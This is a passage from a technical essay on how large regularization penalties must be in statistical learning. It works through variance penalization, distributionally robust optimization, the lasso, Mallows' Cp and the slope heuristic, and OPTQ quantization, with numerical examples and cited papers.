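Five hundred hypotheses is a small class. Suppose instead that the log covering number is d ln n, as for a class with d continuous parameters, and take d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(3M(n)/δ) is about 9,217 and λ = √(18 × 9,217), or about 407. For a hypothesis whose loss has variance 1/4, the penalty is 407 × 0.5/100, or about 2, even though the loss never exceeds 1. The additive term adds another 13.8.

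This guarantees nothing about the risk, and it also distorts selection. Because λ/√n is about 4.1, a hypothesis whose loss has a standard deviation 0.25 lower than another's is selected over it, whatever their empirical risks. The large constants in the covering theorem are only part of the cause. With the factor 2 from the finite-class bound in place of 18, λ would still be 136 and the penalty 0.68. With the theorem's own constants, reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about seven million examples.

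### A convex version

Variance penalization also has a computational problem, which Maurer and Pontil acknowledge. Even if the loss is convex in the parameters, so that every local minimum of the empirical risk is a global one, the standard deviation of the loss is usually not convex. For example, if the loss is the absolute error |θ − X|, with X uniform on the whole numbers from −2 to 2, its standard deviation has more than one local minimum.

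Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, get round this by minimizing a worst case. The empirical risk gives each example a weight of 1/n. They allow other weights p₁, …, p_n, non-negative and with sum 1, as long as

½ Σ (np_i − 1)² ≤ ρ.

These weightings form a neighbourhood of the empirical distribution, with radius ρ/n in chi-squared divergence. The method scores each hypothesis by its highest weighted average loss over the neighbourhood and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest score. If the losses are convex, their weighted average is convex for any fixed weights. The maximum of convex functions is also convex, so the problem stays tractable.

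To see the connection with variance, write p_i = 1/n + u_i. The changes u_i add up to zero, so the weighted average equals L_n(h) plus the sum of u_i times the deviation of loss i from the mean. The constraint limits the length of the vector u to √(2ρ)/n, and the vector of deviations has length √n·s, where s² is the sample variance with n in the denominator. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted average is at most

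L_n(h) + √(2ρ)·s/√n,

with equality when each u_i is proportional to its deviation. This is the variance penalty with λ = √(2ρ).

For the exam threshold of 55 and ρ = 3, the worst weighting raises the weight of each of the 140 wrongly predicted students by 19 percent and lowers every other student's weight by 3 percent. The weighted error rate is 0.167, which exactly equals the empirical risk of 0.14 plus the penalty.

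The worst case equals the penalized sum unless equality would require negative weights. Duchi and Namkoong show that the two are always equal if n is at least 2ρM²/s², where M is the range of the loss, and that for smaller n the worst case is lower by at most 2Mρ/n.

They also give a continuous counterpart to the two-hypothesis example. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and occasionally 0. When the chance of a 0 is 1/√n and the number of examples n is at least 20, empirical risk minimization has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. Their method has an excess risk of at most 45 ln n/n with probability 1 − 4/n. This bound shrinks much faster than 1/√n as n grows, but it is smaller than 1/√n only when n is above about 330,000.

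### What the neighbourhood has to contain

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) traces the idea of minimizing a worst case over distributions to Herbert Scarf's work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The usual justification is that the neighbourhood contains the true distribution with high probability. If it does, the worst case is at least L(h) for every hypothesis at once, regardless of the size of the class.

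Zeng and Lam (2021) build on this argument in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They bound the excess risk by a quantity that depends on the loss of the best hypothesis but not on any other hypothesis in the class.

The argument does not apply to Duchi and Namkoong's method when the data are continuous. Their neighbourhood contains only distributions over the examples in the sample, and a continuous distribution gives those examples zero probability. For data with m possible values, Zeng and Lam obtain a guarantee from a chi-squared neighbourhood whose size grows with m instead of with the size of the hypothesis class. But their theorem requires at least 10⁶m²/(p³δ²) examples, where p is the probability of the rarest value. For ten equally likely values and δ = 0.05, that is 40 trillion.

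*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows that a divergence neighbourhood can match the asymptotic guarantees of the central limit theorem even when it has little or no chance of containing the true distribution. Its size must then depend on how the empirical averages behave across all the candidate decisions. Duchi and Namkoong use a uniform bound for this, so the neighbourhood's size again depends on the size of the class.

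### Class size in the radius

In their introduction, Duchi and Namkoong state a guarantee with probability 1 − C₁e^(−ρ) and suggest a ρ of order ln(1/δ), which looks independent of the class. But C₁ depends on the loss and on the set of parameters, and their covering theorem shows how. It holds with probability at least

1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t), for ρ ≥ 9t,

where N is a covering number on 2n examples. To keep the failure probability at δ, t must be ln((6N + 2)/δ). With ρ = 9t, the coefficient √(2ρ) is then √(18 ln((6N + 2)/δ)), with the same 18 as in Maurer and Pontil's theorem. The convex version makes the problem solvable but leaves the coefficient as large as before.

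For d parameters in a set of diameter D and a loss with Lipschitz constant L, Duchi and Namkoong simplify this to

ρ = ln(2/δ) + d ln(2nDL).

This is ρ = t, a ninth of what the covering theorem requires as they state it. They used the formula in a simulation with d = 50 and δ = 0.05, where the loss is ½‖θ − v‖² plus a random linear term that vanishes at θ = v. At a medium noise level, the formula gives ρ ≈ 600 (λ ≈ 35) for n = 100 and ρ ≈ 830 (λ ≈ 41) for n = 10,000. With 100 examples, a ρ of 600 is large enough for the worst weighting to give zero weight to all but eight of them.

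The method still did far better than empirical risk minimization. At that noise level, its average excess risk was 0.0076 against 0.042 for n = 100, and practically zero against 0.0004 for n = 10,000. But the simulation is an easy test for a large coefficient, because at θ = v the loss is zero on every example. The best hypothesis therefore also has zero variance, and a larger penalty only favours it more. Duchi and Namkoong say that the set-up favours their method.

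On real data they did not use the formula but tried a range of values. One task was to predict from 50,960 features whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein fragment, with about 5,900 training examples. They tried ρ from 100 to 100,000. The term d ln n alone would be about 443,000. For part of this range they report detailed test results:

| ρ | √(2ρ) | Logistic loss | Error rate | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
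|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.171 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 14 | 0.176 | 5.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.194 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 0.303 | 5.7% | 14.7% | 3.3% |

The method minimizes a penalized logistic loss. Every increase in ρ raised the logistic loss, but the error rate fell, mainly on the rare class, which has about a fifth of the examples. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain this difference. Part of the improvement on the rare class is expected from the weights, because at ρ = 10,000 the worst weighting can concentrate on as few as 23 percent of the examples, and many of the hardest examples are in the rare class. This benefit comes from reweighting and does not support choosing a coefficient to bound the logistic risk.

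The other task was to label Reuters news articles by topic, with 47,236 features and about 80,000 training articles. Here ρ ranged from 1,000 to a million. The share of economics articles that the classifier found rose from 68 percent without the penalty to 77 percent at ρ = 100,000, while overall precision rose from 92.7 to 94.2 percent. At ρ = 1,000,000, the share rose to 80 percent, but overall precision fell to 91.2 percent and precision on economics fell from 87 to 75 percent. The theoretical value, d ln n, is about 534,000, between these two values of ρ.

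### The bias from a large ρ

When the number of parameters is fixed and n grows, a larger ρ increases the bias of the estimate. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for smooth losses with a unique best parameter, this bias is of order √(ρ/n), while the random error is as small as that of empirical risk minimization.

A sketch with one parameter shows why. Near the best value θ*, the risk rises like (c/2)(θ − θ*)², and the standard deviation of the loss changes with some slope g. Adding a penalty of √(2ρ/n) times the standard deviation shifts the minimum by √(2ρ/n)·g/c towards lower variance, which increases the risk by ρg²/(cn). The simulation formula gives ρ = 830, whereas ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Using the larger value makes the shift about 17 times as large and the added risk about 277 times as large.

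This bias vanishes if g is zero. Duchi and Namkoong were surprised to find that it vanishes in linear regression with squared loss, normal noise and a correct model, where the method loses nothing asymptotically.

They also show that, when the risk has enough curvature around a unique best parameter, their method learns at the same rate as empirical risk minimization if ρ is at most of order d ln(n/d). When n is far larger than d, ρ can therefore grow with the number of parameters without worsening the rate. The HIV-1 data have nearly nine times as many features as training examples, so this result doesn't show that such a ρ is harmless there.

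## When a coefficient that does not grow fails

In Maurer and Pontil's simulation, a coefficient well below the uniform requirement still selected better hypotheses than no penalty did. But the class had 500 members throughout. If a class keeps growing while the coefficient stays fixed, noise eventually determines which hypothesis the method picks. Linear regression with many candidate features is the clearest case, because an exact formula gives the point where this happens.

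### A penalty that has to outweigh the noise

Suppose the outcomes follow y = Xθ* + ε, where X is a table of n examples by p features, θ* holds the p true weights, and ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². We scale each feature so that its squares average one. The loss is half the squared error, so L_n(θ) = ‖y − Xθ‖²/(2n), and the true risk L(θ) is the expected loss on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. The regularizer is a norm R(θ). Expanding the squares gives

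L(θ) − L_n(θ) = A + v·θ, with v = Xᵀε/n.

A varies from sample to sample but is the same for every θ. The entry v_j is the average product of feature j and the noise, so it measures how strongly the noise happens to correlate with that feature.

The dual norm R*(v) is the largest value of v·θ among all θ with R(θ) ≤ 1. If λ/√n is at least R*(v), the penalty is at least v·θ for every θ, and the uniform bound holds as long as β ≥ A. If λ/√n is smaller, v·θ exceeds the penalty in some direction, and the gap grows in proportion as θ is scaled up in that direction, so no fixed β can make up for it.

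When there is no signal, so that θ* = 0, the dual norm also determines what the method picks. The penalized sum at θ exceeds the sum at zero by

‖Xθ‖²/(2n) − v·θ + (λ/√n)R(θ).

If λ/√n ≥ R*(v), this is never negative, and the method correctly returns zero. Otherwise, a short step in the worst direction makes it negative, because the squared term is negligible for small steps. The method then fits noise.

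*A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) works out the dual norm for several penalties. For the sum of absolute weights, it is the largest absolute entry of v. For a sum of lengths of groups of weights, it is the largest group length. For the nuclear norm of a matrix, which is the sum of its singular values, it is the largest singular value. (For the Euclidean norm, whose square is the penalty in ridge regression, the dual is the Euclidean norm again, and the required λ is about σ√p.)

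Under the paper's general rule, the coefficient should be twice the dual norm of the gradient of L_n at θ*, and here that gradient is −v. Half of the penalty then offsets the noise, and the other half keeps irrelevant weights small. If only k true weights are nonzero and the penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, the total error on the other weights is at most three times the total error on those k.

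### Ten thousand irrelevant features

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalizes the sum of absolute weights, ‖θ‖₁. The coefficient it needs, λ, is √n times the largest |v_j|. Each √n v_j is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the largest of p such variables is about σ√(2 ln p). The weight on the penalty, λ/√n, is therefore about σ√(2 ln p/n).

Bellec (2018) notes in *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso* that statisticians often call λ = σ√(2 ln p) the universal tuning parameter. It grows far more slowly than the √p that a covering argument gives for p free weights. Weighted averages again cannot raise the maximum, so the infinite class has the same maximum as a list of 2p hypotheses, each with a single weight of 1 or −1.

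Now let the features be orthogonal, which requires n ≥ p, and let none of them matter. The problem splits into p separate ones. The lasso sets weight j to zero if |v_j| ≤ λ/√n, and otherwise sets it to v_j moved towards zero by λ/√n. It therefore falsely selects a feature exactly when √n|v_j| exceeds λ. The normal distribution gives the expected number of false selections:

| Features p | Universal λ | False selections at the universal λ | At half of it | At λ = 3.03σ throughout |
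|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03σ | 0.24 | 13 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.29σ | 0.18 | 319 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26σ | 0.15 | 8,600 | 2,400 |

With 10,000 features, the lasso at the universal level selects no features in 84 percent of samples. At half that level, it selects 319 features on average, all of them irrelevant. The last column shows the results when the coefficient stays at a value that was adequate for 100 features.

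False selections also harm prediction. With 10,000 features, the squared error of the fitted values, ‖X(θ̂ − θ*)‖², averages 0.015σ² at the universal level and 74σ² at half that level. Least squares without a penalty has an error of 10,000σ².

Bellec proves that a weak penalty is harmful in much more general settings than this example. For any norm penalty, any features and any true weights, the prediction error is at least as large as a quantity he calls the noise barrier, which measures how far the noise exceeds the penalty in the worst direction. The noise barrier does not depend on the true weights, so a penalty that is too small is harmful whatever they are. Similar lower bounds hold when the data determine λ, as in cross-validation, if the chosen λ is too small on average. For matrices with m rows and no more than m columns, a nuclear-norm penalty needs λ of order σ√m, which grows faster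 than logarithmically in m.

### What lowers the requirement

Correlated features make the entries of v correlated, which lowers their maximum. For 10,000 orthogonal features, the largest √n|v_j| stays below 4.56σ in 95 percent of samples. This threshold falls to 3.47σ if the features are 100 distinct ones with 100 copies each, and to 1.96σ if they are all copies of one feature.

*Estimating the Lasso's Effective Noise* (Lederer and Vogt, 2020) uses the exact quantile of this maximum, which depends on the actual table of features. This quantile is the smallest λ for which the standard bound gives a guarantee at the chosen confidence. In the scaling used here, that bound limits the excess risk to 2(λ/√n)‖θ*‖₁, which has the same form as the excess-risk inequality for uniform bounds.

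Because nobody observes the noise, Lederer and Vogt estimate the quantile from the data:

1. For each trial value of λ, fit the lasso and compute the residuals.
2. Multiply every residual by a fresh standard normal number and find the largest correlation with any feature. Repeat this many times and take the required quantile.
3. Choose the largest λ that equals the quantile it produces.

If λ is too large, the residuals still contain signal and the quantile rises, but more slowly than λ, so the two should meet near the right value. The resulting guarantee does not require Gaussian noise, and it is almost as good as with the true quantile, provided that ‖θ*‖₁ is not too large and p grows no faster than a power of n.

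Correlated features may permit a smaller λ, but each unit of λ can cause more prediction error. Bellec shows that for any λ > 0 and any k features, some true weights on those features give an expected prediction error ‖X(θ̂ − θ*)‖ of nearly λ√k/φ or more. Here φ is 1 for orthogonal features and falls as correlations let features cancel one another.

The required λ is also smaller when more features are relevant. With k strong relevant features, the lasso shrinks each of their weights by λ/√n, which adds kλ² to the squared prediction error. λ then need not exceed every noise correlation, because noise could add a comparable error without changing the order of the total. Only about k of the p noise correlations exceed σ√(2 ln(p/k)), so ln(p/k) replaces ln p.

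Bellec finds a critical value of the lasso's regularization coefficient slightly below σ√(2 ln(p/k)). If the features are well-behaved, the lasso's error at this value is of the best order any method can guarantee over all targets with k relevant features. At or below it, the error stays of order σ√(k ln(p/k)) even if far fewer than k features matter. These results hold in the limit of large p/k, and the corrections are still large at ordinary sizes. For p = 10,000 and k = 10, they lower the critical value from 3.72σ to 1.27σ.

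For orthogonal features, an exact calculation avoids the asymptotics. Suppose that k of 10,000 features are so strong that the lasso always selects them:

| Relevant features k | σ√(2 ln(p/k)) | λ with the lowest error | Squared error there | Squared error at 4.29σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.29σ | 3.24σ | 13σ² | 19σ² |
| 10 | 3.72σ | 2.63σ | 95σ² | 194σ² |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 1.95σ | 610σ² | 1,940σ² |
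| 1,000 | 2.15σ | 1.14σ | 3,300σ² | 19,400σ² |

The best λ in this example depends only on p/k, the ratio of all features to relevant ones. With one relevant feature, it rises from 1.95σ at p = 100 to 3.24σ at 10,000 and 4.27σ at a million. A fixed coefficient therefore eventually fails unless the number of relevant features grows in proportion to p. The universal value is always too large for prediction here, and with 1,000 relevant features it does worse than no penalty.

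The confidence level affects the choice of λ less than early theory suggested. According to Bellec, the first bounds held with probability 1 − δ for λ above σ√(2 ln(p/δ)), but later work obtained them at every confidence level with a λ just above σ√(2 ln p).

### Too small by a factor of two

The lasso penalizes individual weights, but penalties on the dimension of a whole model also have a minimum, which is simple in least-squares regression. Arlot derives it in his survey for outcomes y = F + ε, where F is an unknown signal at n fixed inputs. A model of dimension D is a D-dimensional subspace, and least squares projects y onto it. From here on, the loss is the full squared error rather than half of it, and the penalty is C·D/n.

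Let b(D) be the average squared distance from F to the subspace. The noise contributes σ² for every dimension it is projected onto, so the expected error of the fitted values is

b(D) + σ²D/n,

and the expected training error is

b(D) + σ² − σ²D/n.

Fitting D dimensions of noise thus lowers the training error by σ²D/n and raises the true error by the same amount. A penalty that makes training error track true error must offset both effects, so it equals 2σ²D/n. This is the penalty in C_p, the criterion Colin Mallows published in 1973, and it agrees with the formula for expected optimism.

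The smallest workable penalty only has to cancel the fall in training error. With penalty C·D/n, the expected sum is

b(D) + σ² + (C − σ²)D/n.

Once the models are large enough for b(D) to level off, the last term determines whether the sum rises or falls. If C is below σ², the sum keeps falling as D grows, and the method picks one of the largest models. If C is above σ², the sum eventually rises.

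For example, let n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, and suppose the signal lies in the first 20 dimensions of a nested sequence, and each of those 20 reduces b(D) by 0.01. At C = 0.9, the expected sum is lowest with all 1,000 dimensions. At C = 1.1, it is lowest with 20, and this stays true until C reaches 11, when the penalty starts to drop dimensions that carry signal.

Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart discovered this threshold in the early 2000s. *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression* (Arlot and Massart, 2008) summarizes their result in terms of the ratio of the chosen model's risk to the best model's risk. Below the minimal constant, this ratio tends to infinity as n grows. Above the constant, the ratio stays finite, and at twice the constant it tends to one.

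Arlot's theorem for Gaussian noise covers both sides of the threshold on the same samples. When C is clearly below σ², the squared error of the chosen model is at least 7/8 of σ², almost as bad as reproducing the outcomes exactly. When C is clearly above σ², the chosen dimension is at most n/10 if some small model fits the signal well. Because the constants are loose, with one model per dimension and a failure probability of about 4/n, the theorem applies only from about 153,000 observations, and at that size it covers only values of C below 0.49σ². For ordinary samples, the evidence for a sharp threshold comes from simulations.

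### Reading the constant off the data

Mallows' penalty requires σ², which is usually unknown. Birgé and Massart noticed that the data reveal the minimal penalty, and from it the user can obtain the right one:

1. For every C ≥ 0, find the model that minimizes training error plus C·D/n, and record its dimension.
2. Find the value Ĉ at which the recorded dimension drops sharply.
3. Choose the model that minimizes training error plus 2Ĉ·D/n.

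Statisticians call this the slope heuristic because Ĉ can also be found from the slope of the training error. Among large models, the training error falls linearly with dimension, with slope −σ²/n. If n = 1,000 and the error falls from 2.0 at 500 dimensions to 1.2 at 700, the slope is −0.004, so σ² is about 4 and the penalty should be 2σ²D/n = 8D/n.

In practice, the drop can consist of several smaller drops close together, so Arlot looks for the largest drop within a window of values of C. He also recommends against relying on a single definition of Ĉ in an unfamiliar problem. The line may never become straight, and the jump may be ambiguous.

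The factor of two arises because the noise a fit absorbs equals the error that noise causes, and this equality holds fairly widely. Arlot and Massart extended the result to random inputs and to noise that is neither Gaussian nor equally strong everywhere, with a proof for piecewise-constant models. Navarro and Saumard (2015), in *Slope heuristics and V-fold model selection in heteroscedastic regression*, extended it to piecewise polynomials and wavelets. But when the noise level varies, the right penalty is not always a function of dimension, and its correct shape must be known before the method can be used.

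Arlot (2019) proves in *Rejoinder on: Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* that the jump still occurs near σ² when every model is biased, as long as the bias is about the same for all large models. But the optimal penalty isn't always twice the minimal one. Navarro and Saumard cite a result of Arlot and Francis Bach that the ratio lies between 1 and 2 for kernel ridge regression.

### Many models of each dimension

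The calculation for nested models assumes one model per dimension, or at most a number that grows like a power of the dimension. A method that may choose any D of p features has far more models to choose from, and it can pick the D features that correlate best with the noise. These features absorb much more than σ² each.

With orthogonal features, a penalty of C/n per feature keeps a feature exactly when (√n v_j)² exceeds C. If C is Mallows' 2σ² and there are 10,000 irrelevant features, the method keeps about 1,570 of them and has a squared prediction error of about 5,700σ². Mallows' criterion is nearly optimal for nested models, but it overfits badly when any subset of features is allowed. Raising C to 2σ² ln p puts the cut-off at the lasso's universal level and reduces the expected number of false selections to 0.18.

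Arlot reports what Birgé and Massart proved for this problem with Gaussian noise. The minimal penalty is

(σ²D/n)(1 + 2 ln(p/D)),

and a penalty larger by any constant factor above one satisfies a risk bound. For ten of 10,000 features, the minimum is nearly 15 times as large as for nested models. The extra logarithm is not an artefact of a union bound. Arguments about the best that any method can achieve show that the excess risk itself must exceed that of the best model by a factor of order ln(n/D).

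Results for other rich collections are less complete. Finding abrupt changes in a sequence of n observations means choosing among n − 1 possible breakpoints, and several arguments show that the penalty also needs a logarithmic term there. Sorba proved in a 2017 thesis that a logarithm is necessary for some large collections, but a constant factor remains between the penalties known to fail and those known to work. Some collections of intermediate size also need a penalty strictly above σ²D/n.

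In 2019, Arlot still listed the exact optimal penalty for free selection among orthogonal features as an open problem, and conjectured that it is between one and two times the minimal penalty. The experiments he cites on breakpoints suggest that the minimal penalty differs between Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, even at equal variance. This limits the slope heuristic, because a user can't set the optimal penalty from the minimal one without knowing their ratio in advance.

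### Penalizing slightly too much

Even with few models, the penalty that matches the expected optimism is not quite the best. In one of Arlot's simulations with Mallows' criterion, multiplying the penalty by 1.12 gave the lowest risk, an improvement of about 1.5 percent. Other experiments in regression and density estimation show the same pattern.

One reason a coefficient that does not grow can fail is that the criterion is random. A penalty that is right on average is too small on some samples, and near the minimal penalty the method may choose a very large model. In Arlot's theorem, the bound on risk goes to infinity as C falls towards σ², but grows only like the cube of C/σ² above 2σ². This is only an upper bound on the risk, but it suggests that a slightly too large coefficient is safer than a slightly too small one.

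Arlot also relates the need for extra penalty to the richness of the collection of models. The best multiple of Mallows' penalty is close to one when the collection has one model per dimension, and of order ln n, or up to about 2 ln n, when it has a model for every subset of n features. Collections between these extremes should need a multiple in between, which a calibration that ignores the collection cannot provide.

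Arlot conjectured that the slope heuristic provides this correction automatically, because it locates the jump in the collection in use. In several simulations, it did penalize slightly more than Mallows' criterion. After the statistician Adrien Saumard argued that the heuristic could not make the correction precisely in general, Arlot conceded that he might have been too optimistic. Cross-validation also penalizes a little too much, and Navarro and Saumard observe that this can help in small to moderate samples.

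None of this supports a coefficient several times too large, such as the one that the covering theorem prescribed for variance penalization.

### Finding features, predicting and certifying

How small a penalty can be also depends on its purpose. Mallows' 2σ²D/n is nearly optimal for prediction, but it doesn't reliably find the true dimension. With nested models and known σ², adding a few unnecessary dimensions often fits enough noise to reduce the training error by more than the penalty increases. If the signal is strong and many larger models are available, the criterion selects too large a model in about 29 percent of samples, a proportion that does not shrink as n grows.

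For the probability of finding the true dimension to tend to one, C must grow without limit, but more slowly than n. The common choice C = σ² ln n reduces the error rate in this example to about 0.9 percent at n = 1,000. However, it also drops weak but real dimensions that would have improved the predictions, and Arlot points out that no single procedure can achieve both goals in general. The conflict is milder for rich collections, where prediction also requires a logarithmic term.

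The lasso has the same conflict. With ten strong features among 10,000 orthogonal ones, it predicts best at λ = 2.63σ, where it also selects about 85 irrelevant features, but their small weights do little harm. To select no irrelevant features in 95 percent of samples, it needs λ = 4.56σ, and it then misses relevant features whose weights are not clearly above λ/√n.

With correlated features, even a large λ may not be enough. *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators* (Lee, Sun and Taylor, 2013) shows that a method finds the right model if the penalty has a suitable form and a condition called irrepresentability holds. Roughly, the relevant features must not explain an irrelevant one too well. Suppose two orthogonal features have equal positive weights, and an irrelevant third feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Its correlation with the outcome is 1.2 times that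 of either relevant feature, so the lasso selects it first as λ falls and keeps it at every smaller positive λ, even without noise.

Certification requires another minimum coefficient, because the penalty must cover the gap on most samples, not just on average. For nested models without signal, C must be at least about 8.4σ² for a penalty of C·D/n to cover the gap, excluding the fluctuation that all models share, at every dimension in 95 percent of samples. That is more than four times Mallows' value, even though there is only one model per dimension.

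For the lasso with 10,000 orthogonal features, a certificate for all possible weights at 95 percent confidence requires λ = 4.56σ, however many features are relevant. It also requires a β for the shared term A. This λ is exact, with no slack from inequalities, but it is still more than 70 percent larger than the best λ for prediction with ten strong features.

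## Why the coefficient is too large in high-dimensional problems

In high dimensions, theoretical formulas can exceed the best λ for prediction by far more than the lasso certificate's 70 percent. But "too large" has two meanings, and a coefficient that is too large in one sense can be harmless in the other.

### Loose certificates and over-penalization

A loose certificate is an upper bound far above the true risk. Over-penalization means using a larger coefficient than the one that minimizes the true risk.

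When every exam threshold gets the same margin, λ doesn't affect which threshold the lecturer chooses. With 1,000 students, multiplying λ by ten would raise the certificate for the threshold of 55 from 0.20 to 0.76. This would make the certificate useless, but it wouldn't over-penalize any threshold.

Conversely, a tight certificate does not show that λ is well chosen. Suppose 30 percent of students fail, and let r(h) = 0 for the rule that passes everyone and r(h) = 1 for every threshold. With a huge λ, the method always picks the rule that passes everyone. With 10,000 students, Hoeffding's margin for that single rule is 0.012, so setting β to 0.012 completes the uniform bound. The certificate is then about 0.31, close to the true risk of 0.30, even though a threshold with half that risk was available.

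In high dimensions, λ is too large because the proofs use unfavourable constants, the bound has to hold for every distribution, it counts parameters where the norm or the spectrum matters instead, and it covers hypotheses that the method never returns. Each of these makes the guarantee looser. Each also distorts the choice of hypothesis if λ multiplies a regularizer whose value differs between hypotheses.

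### Constants and worst-case distributions in OPTQ

OPTQ, also called GPTQ, provides a test of the first two causes. It compresses a neural network by rounding its weights to a coarse grid, one at a time. After each step, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded so that the network's outputs on a small set of calibration inputs change as little as possible. If there are few calibration inputs, these adjustments may exploit chance correlations between features, making the compressed network do badly on new inputs. A penalty on the change in the weights reduces this effect.

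George and Saab (2026), in *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization*, derive a coefficient for this penalty. Let r be the difference between the rounded and the original weights, and let X hold n calibration inputs with d features each and length at most R. The penalized error is

(‖Xr‖² + λ‖r‖²)/n,

so here the weight on the penalty is λ/n. If λ > 2R² ln(d/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every r at once, the expected squared error on a new input is at most the penalized error times

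1/(1 − √(2R² ln(d/δ)/λ)).

Only ln d appears, not d, because the error is a quadratic function of r and the proof only has to control d directions. The factor is infinite at the threshold. George and Saab show that the λ with the lowest bound is at least 4.5R² ln(d/δ), the value at which the factor is 3.

For practical use they drop the constants and logarithms and recommend

λ = ‖X‖²/(n^(1/3) min(n, d)^(2/3)),

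where ‖X‖² is the sum of all squared entries, multiplied by a scaling factor that they chose by experiment. A factor of 1 worked well. One of their test distributions draws inputs at random from the rows of a 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, so that R² = 64. The values below are new calculations for this distribution at δ = 0.05, because the paper does not list them side by side:

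| Source of λ | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value that can minimize the theoretical bound | 2,060 | 2,060 |
| Recommended formula with factor 1 | 64 | 400 |
| Smallest λ that satisfies the bound here, with the same factor of 3 | 21 | 13 |
| Earlier default for OPTQ | 0.64 | 10 |
| Earlier default for Qronos, a related method | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The theoretical value is 32 times the recommended one at n = 64 and five times at n = 1,000. The recommended value grows like n^(2/3), while the theoretical lower limit doesn't change with n, so the recommended value exceeds that limit above about 12,000 inputs.

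George and Saab compared the two earlier defaults with five scalings of their own formula on three synthetic distributions, each with 64 features. The defaults did well when calibration inputs were plentiful and the data had a low-rank structure, but they could produce large errors when inputs were scarce. The new formula with factor 1 greatly reduced those errors and kept the good results elsewhere. These results support the theory's conclusion that the defaults were too small. The theory also supplied a useful scaling, but not the constant. The experiments did not test the theoretical value itself. It would have done no harm on the Hadamard data, where the features are independent and making no adjustment is best, but it would do harm on data where adjustments help.

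The last comparison in the table shows why 2,060 is so large. At n = 1,000, each of the 64 rows occurs at least five times in more than 95 percent of samples, so the calibration data cover every direction fairly well and λ = 13 is enough. But the theorem must hold for every distribution of inputs with length at most 8. One such distribution has 64 possible inputs of length 8, each along its own axis and each with probability 0.0071, and otherwise gives an input of zero. In just over 5 percent of samples, one of the 64 never occurs, and λ has to be about 150 to cover the error along its axis. Requiring the bound to hold for every distribution therefore raises λ by at least a factor of 11, and the constants in the proof raise it by at most the remaining factor of 14.

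George and Saab also consider new inputs drawn from a different distribution than the calibration inputs. In this case they need λ to be at least on the order of the largest squared column norm of X, which is n for the Hadamard data. The weight λ/n therefore doesn't shrink as the number of calibration inputs grows.

In classification, uniform convergence requires one sample size that is sufficient for any unknown distribution, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that finite VC dimension is a tight condition for this kind of learning, so a better proof cannot entirely remove the margin needed to cover every distribution. Hyperplanes over 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001, and with 10,000 examples the growth-function bound gives a margin of 1.79. If all inputs lie in a known five-dimensional subspace, the same hyperplanes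 have an effective VC dimension of 6 and the margin is 0.22. The larger margin allows for 1,001 inputs in general position, which this distribution never produces.

### When the norm matters and the number of weights does not

A covering number charges for each weight, including those that can hardly affect the predictions. Rademacher complexity can avoid this. Take the linear predictors w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let every input satisfy ‖x‖ ≤ R. For random signs σ_i, the complexity of the predictions is

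Rad = E[ sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of w·(1/n) Σ σ_i x_i ] = (B/n) E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖,

because the best w of length B points in the direction of the sum. The mean of a length is at most the square root of the mean squared length. When we expand the square, the cross terms σ_iσ_j x_i·x_j average to zero, since the signs are independent, and only the squared lengths remain:

E‖Σ σ_i x_i‖ ≤ √(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ R√n.

Hence Rad ≤ BR/√n, and the number of weights has dropped out. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most c per unit of change in the prediction, a standard comparison inequality multiplies the complexity by c. The margin is then

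2cBR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With B = R = c = 1, d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the norm-based margin is 0.032, or λ = 3.2. The covering count at precision 1/n gives λ of about 72 and a margin of 0.72, and the best choice of precision lowers the margin only to 0.54. With a million weights, the norm-based margin is still 0.032, while the covering margin at precision 1/n exceeds 20.

The norm-based λ can still grow with the dimension, because R can. If each of the 1,000 features is 1 or −1, then R = √1,000 and the norm-based λ is about 64, hardly better than the value from the covering count. But the derivation actually uses the average of ‖x_i‖², which estimates the total variance of the features when they are centred. If the j-th feature has variance 1/j², this total stays below 1.65 for any number of features. So the bound depends on the spectrum, the list of variances μ_1, μ_2, … along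 the principal directions of the inputs.

The spectrum also determines how many dimensions a penalized fit uses. For ridge regression, Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, measure this by the effective degrees of freedom,

Σ μ_j/(μ_j + κ),

where κ is the weight on the squared norm when the loss is an average. A direction counts almost fully if its variance is far above κ and hardly at all if it is far below. With ten directions of variance 1, 990 of variance 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the thousand weights amount to about 19 effective dimensions.

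### Ridge regression with equal features

Ridge regression makes it possible to compare such counts with the coefficient that actually predicts best. Here λ is the coefficient in the unnormalized objective

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²,

and dividing it by √n gives the value in the √n convention when L_n is the average squared error.

Suppose first that the d features are orthogonal and the squares of each average one. Ridge regression then multiplies every least-squares weight by n/(n + λ), so the expected squared error of the weights is

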